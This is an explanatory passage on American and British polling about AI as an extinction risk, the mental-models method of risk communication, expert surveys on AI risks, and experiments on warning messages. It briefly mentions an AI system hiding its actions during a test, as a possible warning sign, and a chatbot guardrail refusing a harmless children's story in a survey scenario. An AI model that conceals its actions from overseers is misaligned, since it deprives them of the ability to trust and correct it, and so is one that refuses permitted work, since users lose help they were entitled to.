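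The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of extinction risks, asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction. The question did not mention AI. In the latest survey, 24% of respondents named it.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? (paraphrase) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
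| Politico and Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How big is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | US adults from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? (paraphrase; one item on a list) | 33% high risk |
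| Existential Risk Observatory | Probably 2026 | 300 US adults from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies | List three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | 24% named AI |

The first three polls agree much more closely if one counts only the stronger answers. In the Quinnipiac poll 38% were very concerned, in the Politico poll 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, and in the ABC poll 33% saw a high risk. The larger headline figures also include people who gave a middling answer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be somewhat concerned about it and still deny that the risk is high.

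Some of this agreement may be luck. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues suggested that being very concerned about an outcome is different from thinking it likely.

The choice of cut-off also affects how divided the country looks. The Blaze stressed how closely left and right agreed, and 17% on each side did think destruction almost certain. But the figures rise to 43% on the left and 34% on the right when those who saw a significant risk are included. The ABC poll found a wider gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

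The 17% is hard to take literally. If one adult in six were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, the issue would probably dominate their politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, carried out for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Pollsters call an issue's rank among people's concerns its salience. Of the voters who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

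Voters who leave extinction out of their top two issues may still care about it. They may think it is a long way off or that no politician can prevent it, and those short of money may use both choices on financial concerns. Some may also have called extinction likely without having thought much about it before the pollster asked.

### How the wording changes the answer

Polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the wording by comparing them. That effect is easier to see in a survey by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, which asked the same 2,444 American adults several questions in April 2023. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, only 4% picked AI, while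 42% picked nuclear war. In daily life, 28% worried at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects. A journalist could have reported any of these AI figures as the share of Americans who feared AI.

The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question without a time limit, and 44% of respondents called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Respondents could consider the distant future, but this may not explain the whole gap between the two polls, because they also offered different answer choices.

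Another problem is that the word "concerned" is ambiguous. YouGov found that 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might take this as a question about how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When Rethink Priorities asked only about worry in everyday life, fewer than 10% said they worried a lot. Quinnipiac's 2026 question has the same ambiguity.

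These levels of worry are out of date. By December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But there is no reason to think people have become less sensitive to how survey questions are worded.

The way a poll describes AI may also affect people's answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Monmouth's smaller sample (805 people) and different answer options may also explain some of the gap.

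A pollster can also change its own question. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported that when Quinnipiac asked in 2023 whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, 54% chose "threaten" and 31% chose "help". That 54% can't be compared directly with the 73% in 2026 to measure how much fear grew, because the 2023 question made people choose between two outcomes, while the later one let them express concern about survival and still hope for benefits.

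Polls can also collect opinions that people barely hold. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on whether they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 Americans how AI would affect various things over the next ten years, it offered "not sure" as an answer, and 26% chose it for household utility costs. People presumably don't understand AI's threat to human survival better than its effect on their utility costs. They may find it easier to report a feeling than to make a forecast, and they are more likely to admit ignorance when the pollster offers that as an answer.

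The Existential Risk Observatory noticed something similar when it asked people for the probability of extinction. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't seem to see AI as an extinction risk.

### What people name without a prompt

A closed question offers a set of answers, while an open question lets people reply in their own words. Because an open question doesn't suggest AI as an answer, it comes closer to showing whether people already had the danger in mind. This makes the Observatory's results useful despite their small samples. The share of people naming AI among three possible causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The Observatory gave no date for the latest result, but described itself as more than five years old at the time, which suggests 2026.

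With 300 people, chance can easily move a figure of 15% by about four points in either direction. The rise from 12% to 15% could be noise, but the rise from 15% to 24% is probably too large for that, and the rise over the whole series certainly is. The series can't establish the level among all Americans, because people who sign up for online studies probably spend more time online than average and may have heard more about AI. The Observatory calls the method rough, says that some participants don't take every question seriously, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself.

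Its coding rule is also crude, because it counts "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". It therefore classes someone who writes "robots" after watching a film as aware, but misses someone who has a particular AI disaster in mind and writes "technology".

Another problem is that respondents could give only three answers. A reader of the Observatory's results objected that a person may know the claim that AI could cause extinction but leave it out because they think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely. The Observatory doubted that this mattered much, since few people have three other serious extinction worries.

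The British survey by Rethink Priorities gives some reason to disagree. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and the great majority named three. Some may have added answers only to complete the list, but the limit of three could still have kept them from mentioning AI. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Rethink Priorities suggested that they may have had room for AI because they mentioned climate change much less often.

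After weighting its sample to match the adult population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted. In 2023, YouGov asked the British public to choose up to three possible causes from a list, and about 17% chose AI. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% naming it unprompted and 38% choosing it from YouGov's list. This is partly because most people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen only two causes, which would lower every figure. AI still got a higher figure in the YouGov poll, so including it on the list probably made a real difference.

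Survey answers about bees illustrate how naming a threat can lead more people to choose it, as support theory predicts. YouGov's list included bees dying out, and as many people chose that as chose AI. Rethink Priorities let people answer in their own words and sorted the answers into 20 categories, developed partly from a pilot study, none of which was for bees. A few people may have mentioned bees and been counted under "environment", but evidently too few to need a separate category.

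Rethink Priorities offered two explanations for why people choose AI more often when a survey lists it as a possible cause of extinction. People may not think of AI as a cause until somebody suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may have already thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on an official list would reassure them. Only the first explanation would mean that they lacked awareness.

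The American poll of 2023 provides a weak test of the second explanation. Respondents estimated how many others thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people who hide their own view will still report other people's honestly. The median guess was 13%, while 9% expressed the view themselves. Some people may have been hiding their fear, but Rethink Priorities noted that people may just be bad at guessing what others think. A better test would be to randomly give half of a sample the list and the other half a blank space, in the same week, and then ask those who left AI out whether they had considered it.

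### AI beside war, climate and disease

When British adults named extinction risks in 2024, three-quarters mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction, and 42% specifically mentioned nuclear or other such weapons. Climate change followed at 58%, then pandemics at 37% and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. AI, at 9%, was about level with natural disasters (10%). The order was much the same on YouGov's list, so AI's low rank doesn't depend on the open format. In the American poll of 2023, AI also ranked below all four other named causes, including asteroids.

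People have had decades of films, memorials and news about nuclear war. An asteroid strike is a better comparison for AI because no living person has experienced a catastrophe from either one. Yet asteroid strikes came to mind for more than twice as many people in Britain as AI did. An asteroid strike makes a simple story, in which a rock falls and everyone dies, and Tversky and Kahneman's account of imagination predicts that a simple story should make a threat come to mind more easily.

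AI ranks much higher when surveys ask about general worries rather than extinction. Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. AI had placed low in a ranking of concerns across five countries a year earlier. Interest in AI probably grew in between, but two surveys of different countries can't show by how much.

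"Geopolitical rivalries" is also an abstract phrase, and few people worry much about rivalry itself. A person who fears a Russian attack may well think of that as war rather than rivalry, so the result doesn't show that people in these countries feared AI more than war.

This doesn't contradict the British survey either. People who worry about AI over the next five years may be worried about losing their jobs, and job losses were among the most common fears in the 15-country poll, along with misuse and loss of control. Someone worried about work could consistently leave AI off a list of extinction risks. AI can therefore rank high as a public concern even if hardly anyone connects it with catastrophe.

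Among the 15 countries, people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, and people in Vietnam, India and Brazil also expected more good than harm. GZERO Media linked the pessimism to fears for office and entry-level jobs, and the optimism to hopes of economic growth. Most polls about AI and extinction come from the US, so they describe an unusually pessimistic public.

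### AI as a weapon and as a race

People can understand AI as a familiar kind of threat if they think of it as another weapon a hostile state could use. Americans readily accept that idea when a pollster suggests it. According to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Gallup carried out the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American technological competitiveness.

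This question is closed, with a long deadline and a vague verb. An AI "attack" could mean anything from fake videos before an election to a swarm of armed drones, and someone who expects any one of these would agree. An open question about what worries people in AI would be more informative, since it would show how many bring up foreign governments themselves.

In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Slightly more than half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This doesn't clearly support the geopolitical view, because "humans" includes fraudsters, terrorists, companies and a person's own government as well as foreign ones. The question separates misuse from loss of control but doesn't show whom people expect to misuse AI.

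Making respondents choose between the two dangers also hides how many fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults, taken on 16–18 September, that asked about each danger separately. A majority worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. So the 33% in the Quinnipiac poll is the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI more than misuse, not the share who fear it at all.

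Polls about competition with China show the same pattern. In the CBS poll, most Americans thought the US must develop AI faster than China. But when Fox News made voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a similar split, 73% to 23%, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026.

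A third method is to have people rate each goal separately. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported such a poll for AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC. Eight in ten American adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Just under half thought competing with China was highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans rated this goal higher than Democrats did.

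These polls suggest that most Americans accept the idea of an AI race but don't see winning it as the top priority. Only 15% were confident that the US would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, nearly half thought the US was ahead of Russia in space, though that question was about the present and so was easier to answer yes to.

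Seeing AI as a race also does little to help people recognize danger. People who see it mainly as a contest with China know who the rival is and what losing would mean, but they haven't learned what an AI attack would look like from home. The first sign might be a failed payment or a hospital cancelling appointments.

### What agreement with a listed risk leaves out

The 73% of Americans who see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems only had to judge a danger that the pollster had described. Some may have pictured a criminal using AI to write malicious software, and others an AI agent breaking in without instructions. Others may have reasoned that computers get hacked and AI is good with computers. The poll counts them all equally and doesn't show how many could have named hacking unprompted, explained how it might hurt them or said what they would do about it.

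An open question improves on this only a little. A person who answers "AI" shows that they have heard of the danger, which is the lowest of the four levels of awareness, but not that they know its pathway or its signs. The share of the Observatory's participants who could explain how AI might cause extinction is therefore more likely to be below 24% than above it, although a few who could may have put other dangers first.

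Some surveys do test knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked American voters what AI could already do and scored their answers out of 16. It rated 24% of them as high (at least 12 correct answers) and 61% as moderate (8 to 11). The remaining 15% scored 7 or lower. The institute concluded that many voters recognise what AI can do but are less aware of some of its negative aspects.

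To understand a voice-cloning scam, people must know that AI can copy a voice, but that is only the first step in the pathway. People who overestimate AI also have an advantage on tests of this kind. A voter who believed that AI could already do everything would be right about every ability it has and wrong only about those it lacks. To detect overestimation, a test needs to include plenty of abilities that AI lacks, just as a test of spotting fake voices needs real ones.

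A follow-up interview can reveal more about a person's fears than a poll does. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, loading and unloading. He mentioned the film *Terminator* when discussing the danger of AI killing people, and said he didn't know where things would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

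## What people can describe of AI harms, compared with experts

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works and how it can go wrong. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, seems to have had a detailed model of how AI could take his job, but not much of one for how AI could kill people. Polls seldom detect such differences, but risk researchers have a method for finding them and using them to decide what to tell people.

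### The mental-models method

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out the method in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw an expert model of the hazard, usually a diagram in which an arrow from one box to another means that the first thing affects the second. The diagram is a harm pathway with all its branches, including the points where someone could step in.
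2. They interview members of the public, starting with a request as open as "tell me about climate change". The interviewer asks people to say more about whatever they raise, and at first avoids introducing anything they haven't mentioned. The researchers then compare the answers with the diagram to see what is missing or wrong.
3. They turn the beliefs from the interviews into a questionnaire for a larger sample, to find out how common each gap or error is.
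4. They write material that fills the gaps and corrects the errors that matter for people's decisions, and leave out what people already know.
5. They test drafts on readers, for instance by asking them to think aloud as they read or to apply the advice to a new situation, and then revise.

The researchers listen to people in the second step before offering them a list in the third, because a closed question can put an idea into people's heads, as the surveys on extinction suggest.

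Bostrom, Morgan, Fischhoff and others used the method on climate change in Pittsburgh in the early 1990s. The expert model was mainly that burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which traps heat and changes the climate. Most of the people they spoke to had heard of global warming and thought it both bad and likely. But they often confused it with the hole in the ozone layer, and few seemed to know how much carbon dioxide from fuel mattered. When asked what to do about it, they tended to suggest things that are good for the environment in general, and couldn't tell these from steps that would slow warming.

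These people were worried about climate change, and some were ready to act, but on the wrong causes. A leaflet about the dangers of climate change would have told them what they already believed. They needed to learn that burning fuel releases carbon dioxide.

When researchers repeated the survey in 2009 with similarly well-educated people, hardly anyone still blamed the ozone layer, and many more people named energy use without prompting. Many also made a new error, naming natural cycles as a main cause. The researchers attributed the improvement to years of heavy coverage in politics and the media. So public mental models can improve a good deal in 17 years, but this comparison can't show whether carefully written leaflets would improve them faster.

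### What people noticed and missed about chatbots

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first three steps for generative AI, which produces text and images. The Carnegie Mellon University team used a list of failure modes instead of a diagram. Failure modes are recurring ways in which an AI system, its makers or its users cause harm. The team reasoned that AI will keep spreading to new settings and causing new harms, while the underlying failures stay much the same.

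The team made up a chatbot called Waso, so that opinions of a real product wouldn't affect the answers, and wrote 24 short scenarios about it, two for each of 12 failure modes. Many of the scenarios came from real incidents. In August 2025 they gave each of 960 American adults one scenario. About half read only how someone was using Waso, for example to find recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and wrote down something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong and rated how likely that was in real life. In the allergy scenario, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal containing nuts and gave no warning. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

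When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of their answers mentioned poor output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts (hallucinations). People rarely mentioned malicious use, how developers collect and use data, developers' failure to explain a system's limits, or uses that developers didn't expect. Li and colleagues think this is because people notice the faults they run into. A user can see a made-up fact on the screen, but can't see whose writing or personal details went into the system. The few participants who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and this may be partly why they stayed away.

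The consequences people described show more about each failure mode. Only about 20 people read each version of a scenario, so the counts in brackets are rough.

| Failure mode | What went wrong in one scenario | Top consequence, from people who read only the use | Top consequence, from people who also read the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Waso cited a law that doesn't exist in a dispute about a fence | Legal trouble (14) | Legal trouble (17) |
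| Lack of common sense | Waso said that no African country starts with K | Lost time (13) | False beliefs (7) |
| Faulty safety guardrails | Waso refused to write a story with child characters | Lost trust (10) | Lost time (8) |
| Output unfit for the context | Waso answered a student's request for a summary with gibberish | Trouble at college (15) | Lost time (12) |
| Problematic data collection and use | Waso gave a bored user a real person's contact details | Lost time (8) | Disclosure of private details (10) |
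| Poor-quality data | Waso changed a female executive's pronouns to male ones | Trouble at work (7) | Stereotyping (6) |
| Malicious use | A writer used Waso to invent a fatal train accident | False beliefs (8) | False beliefs (12) |
| Improper use | A lawyer put Waso's output into legal filings unchecked | Legal trouble (12) | Legal trouble (9) |
| Unanticipated use | A college instructor asked Waso whether students had used AI | Trouble at college (15) | Trouble at college (17) |
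| Contested use | A celebrity said that compromising images were AI fakes | Damaged reputation (8) | Damaged reputation (12) |

The other two failure modes were lack of transparency about a system's limits and undisclosed or unwelcome use. In the scenario for the first, a "robot veterinarian" recommended putting down a dog with diarrhoea, and 12 readers named loss of life as a harm. In the scenario for the second, students had Waso write their essays, and every reader rated this very likely to happen.

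Li and colleagues report that people usually expected the same consequences whether or not they had read about the AI's failure. For example, they expected legal trouble when the scenario involved a fence dispute and trouble at college when it involved homework. But in the contact-details scenario, people who knew only that a bored user had asked for fun places to visit mostly expected a waste of time, while about half of those who read about the failure recognised it as a disclosure of private information. So people can recognise a harm when they read about it, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

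People can also foresee a harm without identifying its cause. Eight of the people who read that a newspaper let its writers use Waso expected false beliefs to spread, but people across the survey rarely mentioned malicious use. Some of them probably pictured a chatbot making mistakes rather than a colleague lying. A reader who thinks this way would check an article for errors but might never ask who wanted it written.

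Participants didn't always think of the most likely failures first. They mostly thought of faults in Waso's answers, but among failures they had read about, they gave higher ratings to those that came from how people use AI. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain this, since misuse is also the most common kind of failure in publicly reported incidents.

Participants thought most of the failures and consequences were likely. In an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, people thought most risks of chatbots were unlikely, apart from unhelpful answers and misinformation. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenarios, which are easier to relate to than an abstract risk. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. The scenarios therefore probably raised the ratings, so the ratings aren't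 a neutral measure of what people believed beforehand.

The participants had also used AI more than the general public. Of them, 93% had used a generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, while the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The title of the recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted users. People who seldom use chatbots have had fewer chances to notice one giving made-up facts, so the wider public may be less aware of that failure. Judging by the few non-users in the sample, the public may be more aware of how companies collect data.

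Most scenarios also told participants to imagine they were using Waso. Li and colleagues accept that this may have discouraged participants from thinking of the user as malicious, so the survey may understate how many people know about malicious use. Because the survey was written, nobody could follow up on an answer like "it could give wrong information" by asking how that happens and who gets hurt.

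The survey's biggest limitation for advanced AI is its choice of scenarios. All 24 involve text or images from a chatbot or a game, or someone's use of them, and none involves an AI agent, a biological weapon or loss of control. People who miss the data collection behind a chatbot they use every day are unlikely to do better at spotting dangers they have never encountered, but the survey didn't test this.

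### Autonomy, feelings and fear

People's beliefs about what kind of thing an AI is can also affect how frightening it seems. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated two beliefs that often go together, that an AI is autonomous (able to govern itself) and that it is sentient (able to sense and feel). In four experiments with 2,702 participants in total, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, and measured people's reactions. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

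Reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI in general as more threatening. Reading about a sentient AI had an inconsistent effect on perceived threat, but it did more to convince people that the AI had a mind and deserved moral concern. It also tended to make people see the AI as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of reading about autonomy on perceived sentience.

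People have good reason to fear autonomy in AI more than feelings, because an AI that acts by itself can do damage whether or not it feels anything. But the same instinct could mislead them about companion chatbots. A warm, expressive chatbot may not alarm people much, even though becoming dependent on one is among the harms they are most likely to experience.

The descriptions of autonomy raised perceived threat but did not affect people's support for regulating AI. They also didn't explain how a harm could come about or what signs to look out for. Pauketat and colleagues use "mental model" more loosely than Morgan and his co-authors do, to mean an idea that a sentence or two can bring to mind. Their experiments therefore show how easily a description can change how worried people are, which is different from improving their understanding.

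### Films, news and experience

Fiction has long combined autonomy and sentience. As Pauketat and colleagues note, the first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play in which the robots rebel, and writers cast AI as a villain long before AI existed.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, examined this tradition in a 2018 report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It found that popular English-language stories about AI tend to be either extremely hopeful or extremely fearful, and usually give AI a human-like body. The Society was concerned that these stories could draw public debate away from the systems already in use, most of which have no body.

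Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal then surveyed about 1,100 British adults for "Scary Robots", published in 2019. Asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. The researchers also asked for reactions to eight common stories about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two of the eight, in which AI made life easier or longer, produced more excitement than concern. Cave and Dihal had also worked on the Royal Society's report, so the survey and the report aren't independent evidence. The researchers supplied the eight stories, so the reactions can't show which stories people would have come up with themselves.

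Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a "notable share" of people's answers to Pew's open questions had mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She didn't give a figure. Yam thought films had prepared people to distrust AI in a way they hadn't for earlier inventions, and she couldn't recall a film about a sinister smartphone.

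People who name a film may have learned their fear from it, or they may have worried for other reasons and used a well-known title as shorthand. Neither the British survey nor Pew's answers can show which, because nobody compared similar people who had and hadn't seen the films.

Films also don't seem to supply people's main worries. When Pew asked people who saw high risks in AI to explain why in their own words, the most common theme was the erosion of human abilities and relationships, at 27%. One schoolteacher wrote that children were handing the difficulty of a task to AI and missing "the struggle of what real learning is". The teacher was describing a short harm pathway from experience, in which a child meets a hard problem, gives it to a chatbot and never develops the skill. One cue for this harm would be a pupil who hands in good work but can't explain it. Films rarely show people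 what an AI harm would look like in their own classroom or office.

News can also add to people's mental models. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 11.6% of people mentioned environmental damage when explaining their opinion of generative AI's impact, almost as many as mentioned job losses (12.8%). Earlier studies had hardly found this concern, and Li and colleagues suspect that media coverage brought it to people's attention. The climate surveys suggest something similar about coverage of fossil fuels. If so, people can learn about causes they never see, provided that journalists keep reporting them.

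### Why experts have no single model to offer

The mental-models method starts from an expert model. In the climate work, scientists agreed on the model's main causal link, but AI experts agree on much less. Even with Waso, where the failures were short and simple, at least two of the four experts checking each scenario rejected the team's explanation in 3 of the 24 cases. Seven of the panel's eight experts were graduate students, so more experienced people might have agreed more often, but larger expert surveys also show plenty of disagreement.

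*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

For one question, experts chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, then disinformation and influence campaigns at 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

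Experts also estimated how severe the risks in their own field could be, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. The average expert still gave five of the risks a chance above 10% if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

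These figures sound much more alarming than the first set, though they come from the same people. They can't be added together, because one event could count under several risks. They also aren't estimates of extinction, since a loss of $100 billion would qualify even if nobody died. The experts weren't trained forecasters. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be most worried about their own subject.

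Neither question produces a diagram of how a harm unfolds. Experts could agree on exactly how a cyberattack would happen and still disagree about whether it belongs in the top three. Saeri and colleagues also found problems that would make such a diagram hard to draw. Some categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and experts who gave the same severity rating may have had different pathways to harm in mind. Experts disagreed most about the chance of the very worst outcomes, especially for risks such as misaligned AI, which has no track record.

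The experts agreed more about who is responsible. For most risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, and little to the people affected. Members of the public seem to hold similar views. When Li and colleagues asked participants an open question about who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9% mentioned governments or regulators, 46.7% mentioned AI companies and 11.6% mentioned users.

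### The argument over the 3%

Few AI experts seem to worry most about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey led by researchers at University College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had published AI papers: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They ran the survey in June and July 2024 and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, while nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

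In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the researchers' answers, takes the view that talk of extinction misleads the public. She describes a few prominent people dominating the headlines, while researchers mostly worry about how people will use the technology. One respondent wrote that they weren't worried about a machine like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about people using far less intelligent AI for their own benefit. From a list of negative effects, the researchers' top three choices were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, which were also the British public's top three in an earlier survey. If experts and the public already agree on these, a campaign about extinction could distract from dangers that people can do something about.

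On the other reading, the 3% understates how many researchers take extinction seriously, because the question allowed only one answer. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks more misinformation is almost certain could sensibly name misinformation. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

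O'Donovan and colleagues object that questions like this hide researchers' uncertainty and treat them as if they could see the future. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. These are fair reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. But the 3.4% is still not the share of researchers who think extinction is possible, because the UCL question did not cover that.

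The percentages also depend on how answers were categorized. O’Donovan and colleagues counted existential risk separately from worries about aligning AI with human values and keeping it under control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories come to 12% at most, since one answer could fall into several. Karanam concedes that the 3% for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because related worries were counted separately. The "nearly 25%", by contrast, combines worries about criminals who use AI on purpose with worries about people who rely on it too much.

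The second reading interprets the 3% correctly, though the first is right that extinction wasn't among the first things most researchers thought of. Neither reading shows how large the risk is. Only about 5% of the researchers invited to the UCL survey completed it, and many of them worked on applying AI rather than on its dangers. They also answered two years before the intrusions by AI agents that came to light in 2026, so their ranking of concerns may be out of date.

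Karanam also noticed that although researchers often mentioned misuse, few said what kind they meant. A typical answer was that AI is a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands". By the standard the Carnegie Mellon team applied to the public, this answer names a failure but leaves out who does what to whom. The researchers were answering one short question and could surely have said more. Members of the public who give equally vague answers may also know more than they write down, which is why the mental-models method uses interviews.

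Researchers can draw a separate expert model for each AI harm, rather than one model of everything AI might do. The diagram for a cloned-voice scam would be short and hardly controversial, and would show that the target can stop the scam by ringing the real person back. A diagram for loss of control would have more branches, and some of its arrows would need to be labelled as disputed among experts. It could still include steps that an outsider might hear about, such as a developer finding that a system had hidden its actions during a test. People could learn to recognise that sign without first deciding whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

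## Experiments on messages that warn people about AI

Anyone who wants to warn the public about AI has to decide which harm to raise first. Some campaigners start with human extinction because they think it is the greatest danger. Others start with jobs, children or fraud, which people already care about. Researchers have tested both kinds of message, usually by paying people to read one online and asking for their opinions right afterwards.

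### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and responds to it. Critics who share the editors' view worry that dramatic stories about the future distract from present harms that deserve attention, such as biased software and misinformation.

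In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts individual readers from the harm AI already does. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons online for three experiments between February and June 2024. Some people read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

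The extinction headlines had a small effect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

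One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and showed no such difference, so the earlier result may have been a fluke.

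People can rate several harms as serious at once, but front pages, research money and ministers' time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the wider claim too, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the rush of investment in AI and the talk of extinction. It does allow that warnings could distract if they are abstract, deal only with future systems and play down current harms. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

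Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey in which people saw the headlines, and they report no later measurement, so the effect could have faded within a day.

### Which messages people say would move them to act

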